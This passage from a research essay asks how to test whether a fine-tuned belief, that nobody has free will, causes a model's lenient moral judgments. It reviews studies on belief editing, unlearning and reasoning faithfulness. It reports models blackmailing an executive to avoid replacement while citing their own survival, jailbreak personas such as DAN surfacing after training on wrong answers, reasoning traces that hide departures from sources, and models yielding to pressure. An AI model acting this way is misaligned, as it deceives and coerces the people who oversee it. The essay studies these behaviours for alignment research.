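Deleting a premise, by contrast, can make it look less important than it was. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step often had little effect, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by having the model rewrite its reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards, and keeping the versions in which the deleted idea never came back. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences had almost no effect on decisions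 about blackmail and whistleblowing, while sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. To test the denial of free will, researchers should therefore sample alternatives from the model where they can, rather than write their own.

An implanted belief adds another difficulty, because editing the reasoning trace doesn't remove the belief from the weights. After reading the inserted sentence "He acted of his own free will", the model might write "Actually, nobody does" and recommend five years again. It would also recommend five years if the premise had never mattered, but the correction would be a sign of a deep belief. Researchers therefore have to read the rest of the reasoning as well as the answer.

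### Traces from misaligned models

A trace can also contain evidence of a persona. In a study by Wang and colleagues, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini initially often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After the researchers rewarded the model for wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes named other personas, including the "bad boy" persona, AntiGPT, an "edgy persona" and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character from a jailbreak. The researchers used another model to count such references. Models rewarded for incorrect advice made them on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

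The comparison makes a persona shift more likely, as do the persona latents found in GPT-4o. But naming a character in a trace doesn't show that the character caused the answer, and Wang and colleagues didn't report deleting the "bad boy" passages to see whether the answers improved. If a model with an implanted belief wrote "Speaking as a prison reformer" in its trace, that would be a useful warning sign of a persona change. We could conclude little from the absence of such a phrase, since most speakers don't announce what kind of person they are.

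A misaligned model may also give reasons that had little to do with its decision. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary reasoning models, not from models made misaligned by narrow training. Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which four such models sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The models wrote apparent motives such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These ideas were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed the distribution of outcomes (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no change). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations after the fact.

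Models can also depart from their instructions in the same way but write different traces. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts. In 65 per cent of its traces, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without saying so. From the traces alone, we might wrongly conclude that only Claude Sonnet had overridden its source.

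### Reciting a creed

A model speaking as a lenient determinist might write "nobody has free will" because such a character would say it, and then recommend the light sentence that the character would have recommended anyway. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found some signs of this in ordinary moral reasoning. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about stolen food. A judge model placed 86 per cent of the justifications in the top two of six stages of moral development, where people appeal to abstract principles. The stage hardly varied between dilemmas, and some models gave a justification from a high stage for a choice that fitted a lower one. For most models, though, justifications and choices broadly agreed.

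One check is to count how often the model cites the denial of free will where it is irrelevant, such as when grading a weak essay. A model that reasons from the denial should cite it mainly when a question depends on what someone deserves, so a model that cites it everywhere is probably reciting it.

Another check is whether the model settled on its answer before writing the argument for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations as it reasoned. On easy recall questions, the probes could do this long before a monitor reading the trace could. On difficult science questions, the reasoning looked more genuine. If a probe could predict "five years" before the model first wrote about free will, the written argument probably came too late to produce the answer, though the belief itself could still have influenced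 it earlier.

Moral reasoning sometimes changes what models choose. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied situations where two small models often chose an action they had separately judged to be wrong. Both did so less often after reasoning about the stakes than after an equally long task with no moral content. But when following a written rule would harm someone who was absent, reasoning still made one of them, OLMo-3, more likely to follow the rule. Reasoning changed its choice by making it follow the rule it had been given, even where the rule protected nobody. A model might likewise apply "nobody deserves punishment" because it has just written those words, whatever norms it had before.

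### A belief that works in the background

A belief can influence a model's answer even if the model never mentions it. Suppose a model with an implanted belief about free will writes, "Treatment will make him safe, and holding him longer would deter nobody, so five years is enough." This reasoning doesn't mention free will, but the original model might have added that a killer deserves worse, and the implanted belief might be why that thought is missing.

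Macar and colleagues showed how a hint can affect a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. They took reasoning of this kind, gave the same model the first part of it along with the question but without the hint, and let the model finish. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions about what to recall and when to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning.

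Researchers could transfer reasoning from the implanted model to the original one in the same way. If the original also began to recommend five years, the reasoning would contain much of the belief's influence even though it never stated the belief. Researchers could also compare how often the two models write that an offender deserves to suffer, and how much such statements lengthen the recommended term. If these statements became rarer after the denial of free will was implanted, but not after a control implant, the argument about what offenders deserve would be a plausible explanation for the changed recommendation.

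A model's written reasoning can also leave out a persona's influence. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions changed with features of applicants that the models did not cite as reasons, including writing formality and fluency in Spanish. For the juror, researchers could vary whether the killer is religious. The argument about desert gives no reason to treat a religious killer differently, but a secular reformer's attitudes might.

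### Changing the belief inside the model

A more direct check is to change the belief inside the model and see what happens to both the reasoning and the answer. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) did this for facts and the meaning of pronouns. It used questions with two competing answers, such as Paris and New York for the capital of France, and defined a belief as a representation of one of these answers in the model's activations.

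To measure a belief's strength, they took an activation from the model's reasoning and inserted it in place of "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, the activation counted as representing Paris. They repeated this across layers and positions:

dominance of Paris = share of activations that lead the model to write about Paris

Subtracting the false answer's dominance from the true answer's shows which one is stronger. In Gemma 3 27B, the median difference was 0.45 when the prompt didn't mention the false answer, 0.34 when the prompt mentioned it in a neutral sentence such as "New York is a city", and −0.35 when the prompt said it was the correct answer. The measure therefore distinguishes, at least partly, between mentioning an idea and accepting it.

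They then strengthened the answer the model had not chosen by adding that answer's representation at regular intervals while the model reasoned. This moved the final preference as intended in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model, task and direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A case counted as a success if the relative scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

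This is good evidence that internal representations can influence an answer, but the method would have to change before it could test a belief about free will. A model that affirms free will and one that denies it both represent the concept, so finding "free will" in the activations wouldn't show which view the model holds. Researchers could instead use the belief direction calculated from reformers and traditionalists on both sides of the question.

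Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues left the comparison of internal beliefs with written reasoning to future work. Researchers could weaken the implanted model's belief that there is no free will twice, first keeping its original written reasoning fixed and then letting it write new reasoning. Suppose the share of recommendations of five years or less falls from 90 to 75 per cent with the original reasoning, and to 40 per cent with new reasoning. Weakening the belief would then lower the share by 50 points, about 15 of which did not require any change in the written reasoning. If the model kept citing the denial of free will but its answers no longer depended on the internal belief, the citation would look more like recitation.

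### How much a citation is worth

The value of a citation depends on how much more often we would expect it if the belief caused the shift than if something else did:

odds after the citation = odds before × P(citation | belief) / P(citation | other cause)

Suppose a model is equally likely to be an unchanged assistant reasoning from a new belief that there is no free will, or a lenient determinist persona that only recites that belief. If the assistant would cite the belief in 80 per cent of traces and the persona in 60 per cent, a citation raises the probability of belief-driven change from 50 to only 57 per cent, and the absence of one lowers it to 33 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the persona's citation rate is bound to be high, because denying free will is part of the character.

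A controlled edit gives stronger evidence. If reversing the premise changed the answer much more than an unrelated edit did in 70 per cent of cases for the assistant, but in only 20 per cent for the reciting determinist, that result would raise the probability that the assistant was answering, rather than the reciting determinist, from 50 to 78 per cent. But a determinist who reasons from his belief would produce the result as often as the assistant, so researchers would still need questions such as the one about religious schooling to tell those two apart.

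## Withdrawing the belief to see whether the moral change goes with it

A model can cite a belief that had nothing to do with its answer, so researchers would get better evidence by removing the belief and checking whether the answer changes. If a model recommends a five-year sentence for the reformed killer because it believes nobody has free will, its recommendation should move back towards ten years as it comes to doubt that claim. If it stops denying free will and still recommends five years, a persona or fine-tuning drift is the more likely cause.

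The withdrawal has to affect the belief alone. Researchers often store fine-tuning in an adapter, a separate set of weight changes that they can switch off. Switching it off would bring back the ten-year sentence, but it would remove the persona and the drift along with the belief, so the result would be the same whatever the cause. Running the adapter at half strength has the same problem, because it weakens all three at once.

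### Withdrawing the belief by degrees

Suppose researchers measure how often a model denies free will on questions with no moral content. The rate is 90 per cent for the target model and 20 per cent for the control model. After a partial withdrawal, the share of the implanted belief that remains is

belief remaining = (denial rate − 20) / (90 − 20)

In the earlier example, the target model's rate of agreement that the killer should serve ten more years was 27 points lower than the control's. The table shows how this difference might change as the belief weakens. All the numbers are invented.

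| Withdrawal | Denies free will | Belief remaining | Shift if only the belief matters | Shift if the belief doesn't matter | Shift with both kinds of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | −27 | −27 | −27 |
| Weak | 69% | 70% | −19 | −27 | −21 |
| Moderate | 48% | 40% | −11 | −27 | −14 |
| Strong | 27% | 10% | −3 | −27 | −8 |

The last column follows the line

shift = −6 − 21 × belief remaining

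If the belief were entirely gone, 6 of the 27 points of the shift would remain, so the belief accounts for the other 21, or 78 per cent.

The shift may not shrink steadily as the belief weakens. A model might recommend ten years only once it is nearly certain that people have free will. The shift would then stay close to −27 through the weak and moderate withdrawals and disappear near the end. Researchers who stopped at the moderate withdrawal would wrongly conclude that the belief didn't matter.

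### Ways to withdraw a belief

The easiest method is to add a correction to the prompt, such as "The documents that denied free will were mistaken." This doesn't change the weights, so any drift stays constant. But models trained with SDF often resist challenges to their beliefs, so researchers would have to check that the correction had lowered the denial rate. With Sutradhar and Roger's method, they could instead remove the denial from the tag in the prompt, which should withdraw the belief without having to argue against it.

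Researchers could also train the model on documents that presuppose free will. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that, as with the original implant, these documents should agree with each other and state the claim directly. They should also cover more than the cases where the belief makes a difference. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a model with a planted belief that "at most 9" means "below 9". The researchers corrected it only on lists where this belief gave the wrong count, so every correction amounted to "also count the number equal to the limit". In one run, the model reached 88 per cent on items where the two rules give different answers. On lists where the planted belief had given the right count, its score fell from 37 to 23 out of 50 because it had started counting too many numbers.

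If the correcting documents discuss only criminals, they could similarly teach the model to punish more without teaching it that people have free will. The case of the rescuer who may deserve praise helps tell these apart. A model that believes in free will again should become more willing both to punish the killer and to praise the rescuer, whereas a model that has only become harsher would have no reason to give more praise.

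Unlearning is training that aims to remove a piece of information from a model, but the model may still be able to infer it from other information it retains. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model had unlearned that a certain architecture firm created a building in Toronto, but an evaluator could still infer this from related facts the model retained. Likewise, a model that had lost "nobody has free will" could infer it again from "earlier events fix every choice" and "a fixed choice is not free".

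*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the stricter aim of removing enough supporting premises that the model can't reconstruct the target. For a moral experiment, researchers would have to leave the bridging norms in place. If they also removed "people deserve to suffer only if they acted freely", the model could return to a ten-year sentence while still denying free will.

The unlearning method matters too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) compares two methods, one that overrides a model's answers and one that pushes the weights away from the unwanted text. After the first, facts with many connections to other facts were still easier to recall than isolated ones. After the second, the well-connected facts were the least likely to survive, probably because they share weights with many of the other facts being removed. Free will is connected to choice, blame and law, so a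 method strong enough to remove the denial of free will might damage those ideas as well.

Finally, researchers could suppress the belief's direction in the activations. This can change how a model answers as well as what it believes. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B stopped writing straight after its answer 74 per cent of the time on one set of questions. Steering it towards believing the answer raised this to 99 per cent, and steering it away made it almost always write more. Because longer replies can look more lenient, it would be safer to ask the model only for a number of years.

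The direction may also represent something other than belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that a probe's reading on Qwen2.5-7B was only weakly related to truth but consistently rose when the model stuck to a wrong answer. This result did not hold for several other models on new questions. Suppressing a direction like this could make a model more likely to abandon any answer, including the five-year sentence.

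### What a reversed edit leaves behind

Several recent studies have reversed direct edits to single facts in language models, and they suggest that the old knowledge often survives the edit. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied edits such as replacing radium with krypton as the element Marie Curie discovered. For each model and editing method, they trained one mask that sets a small part of an edited layer's weights to zero. The mask made the model prefer the original answer again for 68 to 82 per cent of the edits left out of the mask's training. They conclude that the edits suppress old facts by drawing too much of the model's attention to the new one.

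Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered old answers without changing the weights. They trained 16 input vectors that, when placed before every question, restored the original model's top answer for 80 per cent of new edited facts. A prompt made of ordinary text tokens restored it for 49 per cent. But the method also improved factual recall in unedited models, by 54 per cent relative to ordinary prompting. A prompt that restores a model's old view of free will may therefore have effects besides undoing the implanted belief.

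Removing a new answer doesn't always restore the old one. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deleted the strongest components of the edited weights, where they expected the edit to be concentrated. At the best setting for Llama 3, the model gave its original answer 80 per cent of the time and the edited one 6 per cent, so about one time in seven it gave neither. Researchers should compare a corrected model with the original, since a model that no longer denies free will may not have returned to its earlier view.

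The moral test needs a reversal that removes only the belief. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. In Mistral 7B, with all the edits in one layer, the reversed facts matched the original model's predictions 84 per cent of the time, up from 31 per cent, and the other facts still matched the edited model's predictions 90 per cent of the time. In Llama 3, with the edits spread over several layers, the figures were only 59 and 55 per cent. SDF can change many layers, so a belief implanted that way would probably be harder to remove selectively.

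### When an answer outlives its reason

A belief can cause a moral shift that remains after the belief has gone. When people keep a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was false, psychologists call it belief perseverance. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) summarises decades of related research in which false claims kept shaping people's reasoning after an explicit retraction. A meta-analysis cited in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that corrections reduce the effects of misinformation but do not fully erase them.

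Something similar could happen within a conversation if a model repeats its five-year sentence to stay consistent with what it has already written. Researchers can test for this by giving some copies the correction before asking about the killer and others afterwards. If only the second group gives the five-year sentence after the correction, the model is probably sticking to its earlier answer.

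Corrections work better on people when they include a replacement explanation. For free will, that explanation could itself have moral implications. A compatibilist account of responsibility, for example, might lead the model to give a different criminal sentence than it did originally.

A correction can also push a belief past its starting point. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory, and a debriefing then rebutted the chatbot's false claims. The debriefing lowered belief by 19 points, to below its level before the conversation. A model corrected about free will might similarly end up believing in it more firmly than the original model did, and recommend more than ten years.

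The best evidence on what remains in a language model after a false belief is corrected comes from Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then on the true ones. After the correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons. They also tested the models in a game with yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, where a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The corrected models' answers led to the right city 10.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The figure was 88.4 per cent for models that had learned the true capitals from the start and then received the same correction.

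The false capitals were no longer driving the choices, although this looks like perseverance. The game ended on the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative, so the false training and its correction had together damaged the models' ability to answer such questions. The result comes from one model and three training runs in which false statements replaced true ones. When the researchers instead added the false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent after correction.

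A moral shift that remains after the belief is corrected could be damage from the correction. To find out, researchers should give the control model the same correction. They should also check whether the corrected model's answers still lean towards leniency or have become erratic.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on Facebook posts which claimed that police had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's bushfires, when police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. As training went on, the number of replies giving the figure 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3. But the models got more decisions wrong when the decision depended on the number being large, 86 of 96, up from 78. A model might similarly stop saying "nobody has free will" but keep a vaguer idea that criminals can't help what they do. Researchers would miss this if they used a single question to check whether the belief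 was gone.

### Models that yield to any pressure

A corrected model may change its sentence because it thinks the user wants a different one. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer, without giving reasons. On factual questions, the models changed wrong answers more often than right ones (40 versus 32 per cent). On moral questions, they changed about 37 per cent of their answers whether the pressure was towards the benchmark's answer or away from it.

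The models' initial moral answers matched the benchmark only 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The equal rates may therefore mean that the benchmark's labels bore little relation to the models' own moral views, rather than that the models couldn't tell good advice from bad. But pressure without reasons changed more than a third of the answers. Asking the models to reason first raised the rates to about 51 per cent, and telling them to judge independently lowered them to 16 or 17 per cent.

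If a model returns to a ten-year sentence after being told that experts accept free will, its belief about free will may have played no part. Researchers could tell another copy only that most experts disagree with its view of the case. If that copy increased its sentence by as much, they could attribute the change to compliance.

The implant may affect how readily a model yields. In Wu and colleagues' study, models that had learned to see themselves as incompetent were 7 to 16 percentage points more likely to answer "I don't know" than models that had learned to see themselves as competent, and 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after being told they were wrong. A model that has taken on a hesitant character might give up its sentence after any correction.

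A correction can also make the model drop the persona along with the belief. For example, "Prison reformers have misled you about free will" implies that reformers are unreliable, so the model may stop acting like one. The correction should therefore not mention who made the claim. After giving it, researchers should check whether the model's views on religious schooling have changed.

### Removing the belief and the character separately

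A two-way test withdraws the belief and the persona separately. To withdraw only the belief, researchers could correct the target model about free will while holding it at its existing position on the persona direction. The earlier suppression test withdraws only the persona, by moving the target model to the control model's position on that direction. Researchers would also need a copy with both withdrawn.

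The target model should learn an unrelated false claim alongside the denial, such as the wrong temperature for baking cakes, to control for the effect of being corrected at all. Another copy then receives a correction about cakes that matches the correction of the denial in style and length. The table gives invented shifts for two models, each compared with a control model that received the same treatment.

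| Withdrawn from the target model | Belief and character act separately | Character reasons from the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −27 | −27 |
| The claim about cakes | −25 | −25 |
| The denial of free will | −6 | −2 |
| The reformer's character | −21 | −3 |
| The denial and the character | 0 | 0 |

The correction about cakes removes 2 points, so about 2 of the 21 points that disappear with the denial of free will may come from being corrected at all. To see whether the belief and the character depend on each other, researchers can calculate an interaction:

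interaction = shift with both − shift with the character only − shift with the belief only + shift with neither

For the first model this is −27 + 6 + 21 + 0 = 0, so each cause contributes separately. For the second it is −27 + 2 + 3 + 0 = −22, so most of the shift occurs only when both causes are present. If a shift remained with both withdrawn, it could come from drift that the control didn't match or from a part of the character that the persona direction missed.

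Wu and colleagues' models picked up beliefs from reactions written in the first person, so a model that still speaks as a lenient determinist after researchers withdraw the belief could start to deny free will again. Researchers should therefore measure the belief both before and after the moral questions.

The experiments on claims of consciousness and on AI personhood did not include a two-way test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one on another implanted metaphysical belief. Beckmann and Butlin's experiment came closest to running half of the test, but their edit removed both the claim to be conscious and the character.
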